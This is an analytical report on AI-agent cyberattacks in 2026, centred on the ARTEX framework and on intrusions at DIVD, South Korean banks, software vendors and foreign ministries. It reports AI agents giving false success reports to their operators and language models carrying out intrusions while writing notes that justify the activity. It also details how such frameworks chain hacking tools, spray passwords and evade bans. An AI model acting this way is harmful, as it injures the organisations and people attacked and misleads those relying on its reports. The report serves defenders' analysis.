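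ARTEMIS gave more false alarms than the professionals. In some cases it took a web server's normal response as proof that it had logged in, when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with programs that have to be operated through windows and buttons. Other AI systems did worse than most of the professionals, and Incalmo, which had worked well in the purpose-built networks, got stuck in early scouting and found nothing. The university's IT staff knew about the test, so the study does not measure how well an agent avoids getting caught.

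The best evidence on persistence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, about 14 hours' work for a human expert. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the best single run reached step 22.

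The institute tested a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

These results support CrowdStrike's point about token budgets. Vapor Panda's planning agents used 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, 14 times the institute's larger budget. The additional tokens could have allowed many more attempts, even if the agents used much of the total for rereading.

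### Success, error and human help by summer 2026

Nobody yet knew how often agents succeeded against real organizations. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of about thirty targets. Anthropic describes three break-ins by GTG-10007 among roughly fifty targets, and there may have been others. GTG-50020 tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. These cases can't be combined into a reliable success rate, because a target might be an organization that the agents scanned once or one that they worked on for days. Anthropic also sees only what attackers do with Claude, and many of them were using other models as well.

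Attackers had found ways to check the work of unreliable agents. GTG-50020's workflow retested each finding to see whether it gave working access before adding it to a report. GTG-10007 instructed its agents to support their findings with evidence, and the French-speaking hacktivist used agents to vet findings from different AI models. These checks would catch many invented passwords, because attackers can test a password by trying to log in with it. They would be less useful when an agent overlooks a way in or misjudges which of ten thousand stolen documents matter.

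The agents' need for human help varied widely. In most of Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. GTG-10007's members also did some of the work by hand during intrusions, though only against victims inside China. The ShinyHunters affiliates, who often didn't understand the networks they were robbing, could leave more to their agents because almost any customer database would do for extortion. An espionage group that wants a particular ministry's mail can't switch to another victim when its agents fail, and may need a person to think of a new approach.

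## ARTEX: its release in July 2026 and how it works

ARTEX, released in July 2026, is a free download that takes a goal written in plain language and has language-model agents pursue it with standard hacking tools. Attackers can use it instead of building their own software for directing a model, as GTG-1002's operators had to do with Claude.

### Where the tool came from

The GitHub account Autumn-27 published ARTEX as open-source software, so anyone could read, copy and change the code. Greig, linking to a Wall Street Journal article, names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. According to the FBI, the developer wrote ARTEX in Go, a language whose programs are easy to share because they usually compile to a single file that needs little setup.

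The best-supported release date for ARTEX is July 2026. The FBI gives that date in its alert, as do the cloud security company Wiz and Marchive (2026) in *Test d’intrusion*. Microsoft also dates the release to July, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft détaille comment des hackers soutenus par des États utilisent le framework* (2026), a French summary of Microsoft's November analysis. Greig, writing about the FBI alert for The Record, gives August instead.

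The FBI's estimate of ARTEX's GitHub stars also suggests a July release. A star is a user's public bookmark, and the FBI estimates that ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 within ten weeks. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, ten weeks after 30 July. A project released in August would have been public for less than ten weeks, although the FBI may have been rounding. The August date may come from confusion with the first known attacks, which the FBI places in that month.

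In September, ARTEX won a red-team challenge called "Agent+", according to Wiz research reported in IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). Park's *누구나 내려받는 '침투테스트 AI'* (2026) reports that the security response center of Baidu, the Chinese search company, organized the challenge. The win suggests that ARTEX was good at the contest's tasks, but contest results don't reliably predict how a tool will do against a company trying to keep intruders out.

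In *Solo Pod*, a podcast episode about running ARTEX, Wilson (2026) discusses what ARTEX borrows from Cairn, an earlier hacking framework.

### From a goal to a command

The operator works through a console, a web page that the controller serves. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that ARTEX exposed this page to the internet by default and that many operators never secured it, often leaving the original password in place. Their carelessness is one reason outsiders know so much about the tool. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), for instance, draws on what the security company saw inside attackers' consoles.

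Combining KIberblick's summary of CrowdStrike's findings with IntelFusions' summary of Wiz's, the process runs as follows:

1. The operator enters a target, such as a company's web address, and a goal in plain language.
2. A main agent coordinates the job and delegates work to the other agents.
3. A planner agent looks at what the system knows so far and chooses the next step.
4. A worker agent turns that step into commands for a tool, runs them and reads the output.
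5. The result goes into a shared graph of assets, findings and goals.
6. The planner agents read the updated graph and plan again.

The main agent appears only in CrowdStrike's version. Wiz's starts with the planner, which may just be a simpler description of the same thing.

The tools are ordinary. IntelFusions mentions nmap, which lists the machines and services that answer on a network; curl, which sends web requests; and Impacket, which handles the protocols that Windows machines use with one another. All three take text commands and return text, so a language model can operate them without seeing a screen or moving a mouse.

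ARTEX differs from an automatic scanner because it reads the results. In the October activity that Wiz investigated, the agent first downloaded the code that a software vendor's website sends to every visitor's browser, along with any technical documentation the vendor had left public. It then requested internal addresses named only in such files. A conventional scanner would have tried the same list of addresses at every site.

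The FBI calls the parts that execute the commands "specialized super intelligence (SI) agents", by which it means ordinary language-model agents. "Specialized" probably means that planners and workers have different instructions and tools.

Both the FBI and Check Point say that ARTEX needs very little human involvement once the operator has set the objective. Operators can still intervene while it runs, as Vapor Panda's did.

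### Three rounds of an invented case

Suppose the forty-person accounting firm from earlier hires a tester, who gives ARTEX the firm's web address and asks whether an outsider could read clients' tax records. The graph starts with the address as its only asset and that question as its only goal.

With so little information, the planner starts a survey. Three workers run at once. One examines the public website, one the mail server, and one anything else the firm exposes to the internet. The website is up to date, and the mail server requires both a password and a code from the user's phone. The third worker finds the old client portal that everyone had forgotten. The workers' findings all go into the graph, including some staff names from the website that have no obvious use yet.

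In the second round, the planner gives the mail server a low priority and sends two workers to the portal. One finds a known flaw in that version of the software and tests for it, but the test fails because the former employee had fixed the flaw before leaving. The graph now shows that route as closed, with the reason. The other worker reads the portal's help pages and finds that staff log in with their office accounts. It also finds that the portal doesn't require a phone code.

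The planner can now connect entries that came from different workers in different rounds: the staff names, the fact that staff office accounts work on the portal, and the fact that the portal requires only a password. In the third round, it assigns one worker to check those accounts for weak passwords and another to look for other systems that accept the same accounts. One accountant's password is weak, so the graph gains a working login with limited rights. Because the tax records are still out of reach, the graph also gains an intermediate goal of reaching the file server.

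A hired tester might stop here and telephone the firm. An attacker could let the fourth round begin.

### What the shared graph adds

A single agent could have done all of this in one long conversation, adding each result to the end and rereading the whole record before its next move. That would work well for a job this small, but it causes problems when a job takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

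The first problem is the amount of rereading. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record each time, *n* steps require about *kn*²/2 input tokens. For 1,000 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that is 500 million. Splitting the same work into ten tasks of 100 steps, each with its own record, reduces the total to about 50 million. Having every agent also read a 10,000-token extract from the graph at each step adds only 10 million.

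These figures are made up, and the real saving depends on how much of the graph the agents read.

The single record would also reach a million tokens by the end, near the limit of what many current models can take in at once. Software can shorten it by summarizing the older parts, but a summary may drop a detail that looked useless at the time, such as the staff names in the invented case. A graph can keep that detail as a separate entry linked to the website it came from. Huxiu's August article on agent teams, *GraphWorkflow 提速62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决什么？* (2026), also recommends that agents pass on a compressed, traceable account of the job instead of their raw conversations.

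The graph also makes parallel work easier. Two agents can't sensibly continue one conversation at the same time, but any number of workers can add entries to a graph, and a planner can use one worker's result to redirect another. KIberblick reports that the agents in the Vapor Panda campaign tried web applications, cloud services, mail and remote-access systems in parallel and switched to another route when one failed.

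Recording failures matters because most of what an intruder tries doesn't work, and an agent that has lost track of a failed attempt may repeat it. With the closed routes in the graph, a new worker can see that an attempt to use the portal's known flaw failed, and why. The record also survives a restart, so an operator can stop the job and resume it days later, as GTG-1002's framework already allowed.

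The main drawback is that a false entry spreads. If a worker wrongly reported a successful login, as ARTEMIS sometimes did in the university test, every planner would treat it as real until somebody checked. Huxiu cites research in which teams of independent agents amplified errors by up to 17.2 times, compared with about 4.4 times when a central agent verified the results. The operator therefore has reason to test findings before other agents build on them.

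Adding agents doesn't always help. In a 2026 study that Huxiu describes, teams outperformed a single agent by 80.8% on some tasks and did 70% worse on others. The result depended on whether the task offered independent and useful lines of exploration. Breaking into a large organization usually does, because the organization has many systems that agents can examine separately. A small firm with one well-kept server gives a team much less to divide up.

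### The models it calls

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it sends text to an outside one, usually over the internet, and acts on the reply. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models ARTEX works with, and Greig writes that it can integrate any model. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI make GLM and Kimi, respectively, and Elon Musk's American company xAI makes Grok.

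Because the model is replaceable, an operator whose account is banned can switch to another provider and keep the rest of the system. An operator can also use several models together. In the South Korean case, the attacker's ARTEX installation ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). The attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional sessions in Claude Code. Claude Code normally runs on Claude, but users can connect it to other models, so finding it on an attacker's server does not prove that the attacker used Claude.

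Bot Mutiny reports that CrowdStrike thought this attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. With a reseller, the model's maker may see only the reseller's account, which makes it harder to identify the person sending the requests.

DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models dominated on the attacker-controlled installations that researchers examined. The FBI attributes this to their balance of ability and low cost, and to the missing guardrails mentioned earlier. Price matters a great deal because agents reread so much. At a hypothetical ten cents per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $100. At five dollars per million, they would cost $5,000, so an attacker paying the lower price could pursue fifty times as many targets on the same budget.

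A cheap model may also be good enough because the framework divides an intrusion into small tasks. A worker that only has to run one scan and report the result doesn't need to keep track of the whole intrusion. The Incalmo experiments also suggest this. Nobody has published a comparable test of ARTEX with different models, so it's hard to say how much worse it would do with DeepSeek Flash than with a leading American model.

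DeepSeek's lead may be smaller than it looks, because researchers can most easily examine installations that operators left exposed. Attackers who lock their consoles may also be willing to pay for better models or to run one on their own machines. The finding is good evidence of what careless ARTEX users prefer, but weaker evidence about other users.

### What is new about it, and what isn't

Microsoft's analysis found that ARTEX runs existing tools and introduces no new attack techniques, according to the French site Le Fil IA. Besides Nmap, the site lists Sqlmap, which tests whether outsiders can send commands to the database behind a website, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks on known flaws. Penetration testers have used all three for well over a decade.

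Le Fil IA's claim is consistent with what Microsoft and Wiz reported. Microsoft's summary describes attackers using ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows", and Wiz also concluded that none of the individual techniques was new. Without those reports, there would be good reason to doubt the claim, because AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, which go online without a human reading them first.

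An agent that uses "no new techniques" can still do something a defender hasn't seen before. A technique is a general method, such as exploiting a flaw in a public website. An agent can apply an old method to a flaw that nobody has reported, or combine familiar weaknesses in a way that a company's own testers missed.

ARTEX adds coordination between the tools. Nmap produces a list of machines, and traditionally a person reads it, decides which machine looks promising and picks the next program to run. ARTEX takes over these steps. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), such frameworks automate and chain the stages of an attack, which speeds up intrusions and lowers the skill an attacker needs. The operator no longer has to know what each tool's output means, at least while the attack is going well.

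Parallel work is the other large gain. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that one person can keep track of only three to five active agent sessions, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026). They propose a "Router" that keeps the shared context and assigns tasks to "Workers", which carry them out independently and report back. DeepSeek intends this for office work and programming, but the layout is very close to ARTEX's. An intruder who supervised each session personally would face the same limit, and delegating the supervision to a main agent raises it.

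The attackers GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 had already set up similar systems for their own use, but ARTEX put the coordination, the parallel work and the choice of cheap models into one public package.

Attackers would have had other free tools to choose from even if ARTEX had never been released. McCarthy and Ramati name Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike among the other frameworks that attackers have used, and Park's article includes a screenshot of a Chinese-speaking group running another open-source tool, PentestGPT, with Claude models.

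### How widely it had spread by October

The reported number of ARTEX forks is probably wrong. IntelFusions, reporting Wiz's research, writes that ARTEX had more than 12,000 forks by the time the developer closed the code on 8 October. A fork is a copy of a project that a GitHub user makes under their own account, usually to change it. The FBI's figure for ARTEX is 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which would mean six to eight forks for every star. GitHub projects normally have more stars than forks, because starring a project takes one click and most people who like a tool never modify it.

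Two other sources give a much lower number of forks. Huxiu's *当黑客也开始“有问题问AI”* (2026), published two days after the withdrawal, says the project had several hundred. McCarthy and Ramati of Wiz wrote on 23 November that ARTEX "has hundreds of forks". That would be an ordinary number for a project with fewer than 2,000 stars.

The figures can be reconciled, but not easily. Automated accounts might have made thousands of forks that later disappeared, but the forks would have had to disappear within two days to explain Huxiu's count. The larger number could also refer to downloads, which leave no public copy, or be a mistake for 1,200. Without the original count, "hundreds" is the safer figure.

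Choi (2026), in *원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산*, reported on 21 October that South Korean researchers had found at least 50 copies and modified versions of ARTEX, including one in Korean. This count is consistent with several hundred forks if most people who forked the project never changed it, or if the researchers had found only some of the copies.

None of these figures is a count of attackers. A star may come from a student who never installed the program, and an attacker can download the code without starring or forking it. Scans for running copies come closer to measuring use, but the published ones date from about a month after the withdrawal. On 5 November, Check Point reported 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public. The scanning company Censys reported 1,465 on the same day. Their counts may differ because the companies scanned on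 different days or recognized the console in different ways. Both counts leave out copies behind firewalls and include copies that belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

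## The first attacks with ARTEX, August to mid-October 2026

Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks of its release. The FBI says malicious use began no later than August 2026 but names no victim from that month. The earliest publicly recorded break-in was at a small Dutch non-profit in late September.

### The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

The institute, DIVD for short, relies on volunteers who look for security flaws in other organizations' systems and warn the owners. On 24 September it noticed suspicious activity in its own systems. According to DIVD's account, quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, the intruders came in through Zammad, DIVD's helpdesk software. They used two zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. These let them run their own code on the server with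 the limited rights of Zammad's account, then gain access to root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. From there they reached other services and copied data.

The attackers got volunteers' DIVD email addresses and possibly their contact details, which someone could use to impersonate DIVD staff. DIVD credits its response team and its segmented network with stopping the attackers from going deeper.

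DIVD wrote on 30 September that the intruders had reached root "in seconds". Red Code, a Czech company that sells penetration tests, relayed DIVD's findings in *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) and gave a time of about 12 minutes from first access to root. Both figures can be right if the agent spent most of the 12 minutes exploring the server and needed only seconds to exploit the second flaw.

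The published accounts also don't establish where the two flaws came from. Twelve minutes is extraordinarily fast if the agent found both during the attack, but much less impressive if the attacker had found or bought them beforehand and the agent only had to use them in the right order. Zammad is open source, so an attacker could have had a model search the code for weeks before the attack on DIVD.

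DIVD recorded more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts. Even spread over a full day, that would be about five requests per second. According to Red Code, the agent was reading a mailbox, scanning the internal network, extracting login tokens and attempting password resets at the same time. DIVD described the activity as aggressive, noisy and easy to detect, but the intruders copied data before anyone stopped them.

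DIVD's published evidence that an AI agent was involved comes from notes in the attacker's scripts. In them, the agent justifies its actions and explains why they aren't really phishing. DIVD thought a human attacker wouldn't bother to write such notes. They are good evidence that a language model wrote the scripts, because models usually comment on their code, and one trained to refuse harmful requests might well add a justification.

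The notes are much weaker evidence about how much a person was involved. DIVD called the breach an "agentic AI-powered attack", and the website of its incident-response team, DIVD CSIRT, lists it as "an attack involving AI agents". Both phrases describe who did the technical work, without implying that the agent chose DIVD as a target. ARTEX also needs an operator to set a target and a goal.

DIVD's September statements, as Muncaster quotes them, don't mention ARTEX. DIVD said that sharing more would hinder the investigation. By 3 November, DIVD had attributed the breach to ARTEX, according to Red Code. Neither account names an attacker.

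### South Korean financial institutions

The South Korean break-ins came to light on 30 September, the same day DIVD announced its own. Six days later, Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the attacks had exposed data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. Smalley calls the attacks the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector, though GTG-1002 had made an earlier attempt, targeting financial institutions the year before.

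Two banks account for nearly all of the people affected. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 and Shinhan Bank about 25,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The four figures add up to about 65,200, close to the FBI's total of 67,000.

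*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) gives a larger total, reporting that by 22 October regulators had confirmed hacks at 16 financial companies that exposed data on roughly 100,000 people. That total covers hacks of financial companies in general, some of which may have involved other attackers or tools. The FBI was still using 67,000 in mid-November, and that is the safer figure for the attacks tied to ARTEX.

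The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which would be useful to someone offering fake loans. South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers about loan scams and phishing on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports, citing BleepingComputer, that the attacks also exposed credit card information and sometimes caused outages.

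The attacker broke into several institutions without needing the core banking system. At one bank it got into a service that loan brokers used to check on applications, and at another it got into a system that supported employees working on mobile devices. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Moon that any bank that tested only its central system had left the others exposed. The forgotten client portal at the invented accounting firm is the same kind of weakness.

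CrowdStrike found the attacker's files because the attacker had left them in open directories, which are folders whose contents anyone with a browser can list. It linked the attacks to a single IP address, where a server was running ARTEX. An open directory on that server held a document in Chinese instructing Claude Code on how to carry out penetration tests. The document mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, which also had open directories. These held ARTEX configuration files, Claude Code session histories, and the memory files where Claude Code keeps notes between sessions. According to Bot Mutiny, the targets in these records overlapped with those in earlier news reports, which allowed a high-confidence link to the break-ins.

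The Korean authorities, by contrast, had counted 33 IP addresses by 6 October. One attacker can send traffic through many rented or hijacked machines, so the two findings don't conflict. But a second intruder could have used some of the 33 addresses.

It is unclear how much of the work Claude did. According to Coker, the attacker mainly used ARTEX, alongside Claude Code, to find weaknesses and break in. Some of the Claude Code sessions ran on other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny points out that BleepingComputer's report doesn't identify the model behind the rest. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, says the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and how to find Telegram groups that trade in it. If those questions went to Claude, Anthropic may have records of them, but the company did not respond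 to Reuters.

In another session, someone asked for a security researcher's résumé and gave personal details, including an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but could not confirm it (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). A man who answered a phone number that CrowdStrike had published said he knew nothing about the matter. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) also treats the attacker's identity as unconfirmed. The résumé may have been for a friend or an invented persona, so it is only a lead. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and was after money.

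Meyers considers the attacker inexperienced. When Moon asked what the AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." That included finding the weaknesses and carrying out SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a website to pass their commands to its database.

The answer probably gives the AI too much credit. Sqlmap, one of the free tools that ARTEX runs, has automated SQL injection for well over a decade, and Meyers himself said that the attacks succeeded because the systems had no security and were poorly maintained. The attacker was probably not a complete beginner, having got ARTEX working with several models and, if the résumé is genuine, claimed to be a security researcher. But an experienced thief would not have left session histories where anyone could read them. Bot Mutiny reports that the records also showed no specific plan for making money. The attacker asked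 an AI where to sell the data, which a professional would hardly need to do.

### Japanese companies

ARTEX's developer closed the source code after the Korean attacks (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026), but many people already had copies. In October, attackers used the tool against companies in Japan, according to IntelFusions' summary of Wiz's research.

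The attacks in Japan are the least documented of the early cases. Greig links to a Wall Street Journal report on hacks there involving a Chinese AI tool, and says the attacks hit financial institutions and caused a national scandal. IntelFusions refers only to "Japanese companies". Neither names a victim, identifies an attacker, gives the amount of data taken or cites a Japanese official. The case therefore shows little more than that attackers were using ARTEX in another country.

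### ConnectWise and other software vendors

Attackers used ARTEX in a compromise that affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. On 21 October, Microsoft blamed the China-aligned group Storm-0940 for the compromise. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers, so the staff of a forty-person accounting firm might never have heard of it, even if their IT contractor used it every day.

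A backup service is an attractive target because it usually needs permission to read its customers' mail and files to copy them. An intruder who gets that permission can try it on one customer after another without finding a separate flaw at each. This is called a supply chain attack. The FBI mentions another example, in which AI agents used exposed cloud credentials to modify a company's infrastructure for distributing iPhone apps, but it doesn't name the company.

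In its alert of 13 November, the FBI wrote that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. The text that Hays Post reprinted on 19 November has "attempted sign-ins" instead, which is very probably right. The change looks like the FBI's own correction, since a local news site would have little reason to rewrite one phrase of a federal alert. The later wording also agrees with Microsoft's statement that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed. The first wording may have meant only that the stolen access could reach that many tenants. Neither version gives the number of tenants that the attackers entered, so the 2,250 tenants don't belong in any count of victims.

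Storm-0940 was less conspicuous when Microsoft first described it in October 2024. It was breaking into think tanks, government bodies, law firms and defense companies in North America and Europe, often with passwords guessed by a network of hijacked routers. In about 80% of cases, the routers made only one attempt per account per day, which is hard to tell apart from an employee mistyping a password.

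In October, Wiz investigated very different ARTEX attacks, in which it found an agent targeting the login pages of several IT and software vendors. Wiz says this activity overlaps with Storm-0940. The evidence for the overlap is fairly good, because Wiz published five server addresses and Microsoft attributes three of them to the group.

According to IntelFusions, the agent sprayed passwords in bursts of 20 to 60 minutes, with a median gap of one second between attempts. It concentrated on software engineers' accounts, and some sessions lasted 24 to 30 hours. When a vendor blocked an address, the attacker switched to a new one within minutes. When a login page began limiting attempts, the agent moved to another page on the same server. On sites where anyone could sign up, it opened an account with a disposable email address and immediately requested another company's data.

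Most of these attempts failed, according to Wiz. The attackers may still have thought them worthwhile, because a failed attempt took very little effort and one success at a vendor could give them access to all of its customers.

### Speed, noise and skill

The FBI's figure of under three hours from first targeting to privileged access probably comes from the investigation of Storm-0940, because the FBI cites the same source for the figure and the ConnectWise attack. If so, it describes the fastest intrusions by one state-aligned group, and the typical ARTEX intrusion may be much slower. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 12 minutes at DIVD, because the FBI counts from when the attacker first targets an organization, while the 12 minutes start when the attacker is already inside.

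GTG-1002's agents sometimes took only one to four hours to do comparable work in 2025, before ARTEX, so three hours is not clearly faster, either. The larger change by autumn 2026 was that attackers no longer had to build the framework themselves.

The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy enough to set off alerts, but says the attacks move so fast that defenders have little time to respond. The Dutch case and the attacks on software vendors confirm that ARTEX can be very noisy. It is less clear from these cases whether defenders have time to respond, since DIVD kept the intruders out of the rest of its network and most of the attempts on the vendors failed. The evidence is also biased, because victims are more likely to notice noisy attacks and researchers are more likely to find files left by careless attackers. A patient operator who ran ARTEX slowly might not appear in any of these reports.

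Storm-0940's change of style suggests that it was willing to set off more alarms to move faster, at least when probing public login pages. An espionage group already inside a ministry would have more to lose if it were noticed.

The users of ARTEX ranged from an apparent amateur looking for a buyer to an established state-aligned group. The FBI says the tool lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Of these early cases, only the Korean one really supports that claim, and its targets were poorly defended. The attacker at DIVD had two zero-days, which usually take skill or money to obtain, unless the agent found the flaws itself.

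### Why CrowdStrike separates Storm-0940 from Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike treats Vapor Panda's campaign as separate from Storm-0940's activity, despite the similarities between the two groups. News coverage of CrowdStrike's report includes this conclusion but not the reasons for it.

The public evidence is consistent with Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda being separate groups but doesn't prove that they are. According to Red Code, Vapor Panda used the BLOODALCHEMY backdoor against government organizations in Latin America and the Middle East. IntelFusions's summary of the attacks on software vendors doesn't mention that malware, but most of those attacks failed at the login page, before the attackers could have installed a backdoor. The choice of targets is also weak evidence. In October, Storm-0940 concentrated on software vendors and Vapor Panda targeted a wider range of organizations, including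 foreign ministries, but both have a history of spying on governments and think tanks.

CrowdStrike could have checked for a connection by comparing files from Vapor Panda's own controller with Wiz's list of server addresses, which was public by 22 October, a week before CrowdStrike published its report. Shared servers would have been a strong reason to treat the two as one group. Finding none would be weaker evidence that they were separate, because one team can rent two sets of servers. Even so, analysts would normally keep the names separate until they had better evidence of a link than a shared tool that anyone could download.

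## The campaign of October 2026: its discovery, its targets and the number of victims

CrowdStrike found the campaign through OverWatch, a team of analysts who search customers' systems for intruders that automatic alerts have missed. Bot Mutiny reports that from 17 October, OverWatch saw attacks coming from a single ARTEX controller. If that counts as the first day, the 11-day period ended on 27 October, two days before CrowdStrike published its report.

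These dates describe what CrowdStrike saw, and the campaign may have lasted longer. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Vapor Panda started using ARTEX on 17 October, but the group could have run the tool earlier, or from another server, without OverWatch noticing. Kapko reported on 30 October that the campaign was still active. The figure of more than 200 organizations covers one server for 11 days, and CrowdStrike does not appear to have published a later total.

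The controller also exposed its files to the internet from time to time. Among them, CrowdStrike found the attackers' tools, lists of targets, and transcripts of the agents' work. News accounts give no cause for the exposure. Attackers often expose files by starting a simple web server so that a machine they have broken into can download tools. While the server runs, the folder it shares may be an open directory like those in the South Korean case. If that happened here, it would explain why the files came and went, and CrowdStrike would have missed anything the attackers added and deleted between exposures.

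### What the exposed files can and cannot show

OverWatch normally sees only attacks on organizations that use CrowdStrike's products, so the campaign might have looked like a handful of unrelated break-ins. The exposed files let CrowdStrike connect them to one operator and see attacks on organizations that had never been its customers.

The transcripts are much better evidence of a break-in than a target file or the tools, because they record commands and the responses to them. A target file shows whom the attackers were interested in, but they could have attacked only some of the organizations it lists. The tools show what the attackers were able to do. If an agent asks a server for its user accounts and the transcript contains a long list of them, the agent almost certainly got in, though the server could be a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract intruders.

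An agent's statement that it broke into a system is much weaker evidence, as Claude's false reports to GTG-1002's operators showed. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on that case, suggests that such reports may explain the attackers' low success rate. An investigator who reads an agent's summary without checking the output behind it can be misled in the same way as the operators.

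Transcripts also leave out anything the operator did by hand with other tools. They may not show whether the victim noticed the intruder a day later, or what the attackers did with the stolen data. The victim's logs would supply much of this missing information. McCarthy and Ramati describe an attack that Wiz could study from both the attacker's side and the victim's, because the operator's logs had leaked. CrowdStrike could presumably do the same where a target was its customer, but for other targets it would need the victim's help.

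### Who the targets were

The Hacker News gives the fullest list of targets, and Bot Mutiny's summary separates some of the successful attacks from the attempts. In the table below, "confirmed" means CrowdStrike reported that the intruders got in, "likely" means it thought they probably did, and "targeted" means the accounts give evidence only of an attempt.

| Target | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
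| Foreign ministries of two Latin American countries | Confirmed | Bot Mutiny reports extensive intrusions at both |
| A third foreign ministry, perhaps the Central American one | Likely | Bot Mutiny gives the assessment, and The Hacker News lists a Central American ministry |
| Foreign ministries in Asia and the Middle East | Targeted | The Hacker News |
| An interior ministry in the Middle East | Confirmed | Bot Mutiny |
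| One European country's presidency, prime minister's office and foreign ministry, and its defense, justice, finance and intelligence bodies | Targeted | The Hacker News |
| A Greek government body | Confirmed | Zorz quotes CrowdStrike's description of the break-in |
| 19 US organizations in pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, defense, nuclear energy and finance | Targeted, with at least two pharmaceutical break-ins that probably belong here | The Hacker News and KIberblick |
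| Telecommunications providers in the US and Belgium | Targeted, possibly compromised | Only Red Code calls them victims |
| Telecommunications providers in the Philippines | Targeted | The Hacker News |
| At least 12 others, including US think tanks and European government bodies | Targeted | Zorz reports password spraying |

It is unclear which ministry CrowdStrike meant by the likely third one. Bot Mutiny mentions it directly after the two Latin American ministries, which suggests it is the Central American ministry on The Hacker News' list, but it could also be the one in Asia.

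None of the accounts reports that Vapor Panda broke into a president's office. Kapko's list includes the European country's leading offices, but it introduces all its entries as "targets and confirmed victims" without saying which are which. An attempt on a presidency is still some evidence of what the group wants, but having an agent scan one more address takes an attacker very little effort.

The 19 American organizations belonged to a single "engagement", or job given to the agents by the operator, according to Bot Mutiny. The accounts describe deep access at two pharmaceutical companies. KIberblick reports that the intruders gained an enterprise administrator's account at one. At the other, they gained full control of containers, the sealed-off units in which many companies run their software. Neither KIberblick nor Zorz places these companies among the 19, but they probably were, because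 Red Code lists American pharmaceutical companies among the victims.

These notable targets are a small part of the total. The table lists 36 organizations, or 48 with the 12 at the bottom, if each office counts as one organization and each country as one telecommunications provider. The real number is somewhat higher if the attackers targeted several providers in one country. Even so, the public does not know the industry or the region of roughly three quarters of the organizations in CrowdStrike's count.

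The list of notable targets also omits at least three of the 14 countries, because the targets on it, leaving out the 12, were in 11 countries at most. KIberblick notes that Germany, Austria and Switzerland do not appear in the report.

CrowdStrike presumably chose its examples because they were important. The other 150 or so targets could be equally sensitive or ordinary companies with an outdated server. Kapko's headline refers to "140 sensitive targets", but nobody has published enough to show that 140 of the targets were sensitive.

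### The Greek government body

Only the Greek government has since provided some evidence of its own. CrowdStrike reported that an agent had read mailboxes at a Greek government body and then reached its internal network. Ethnos' *Πώς έγινε η κυβερνοεπίθεση στο υπουργείο Εξωτερικών* (2026) identifies that body as the Foreign Ministry.

Michalis Bletsas, the head of Greece's National Cybersecurity Authority, has linked an attack on the Greek Foreign Ministry to a known Chinese group, according to *Greek Foreign Ministry cyberattack linked to known Chinese hacker group* (ProtoThema, 2026). *China-Linked Hackers Breached Greece's Foreign Ministry, Cyber Chief Says* (Carassava, 2026) reports that the intruders reached data on diplomats and other staff. They also entered the unclassified system that carries diplomats' official correspondence, according to *Chinese hacking group suspected in cyberattacks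 on Greek ministries* (IANS, 2026), which cites an Athens outlet. Government sources maintain that the intruders did not get into the classified network.

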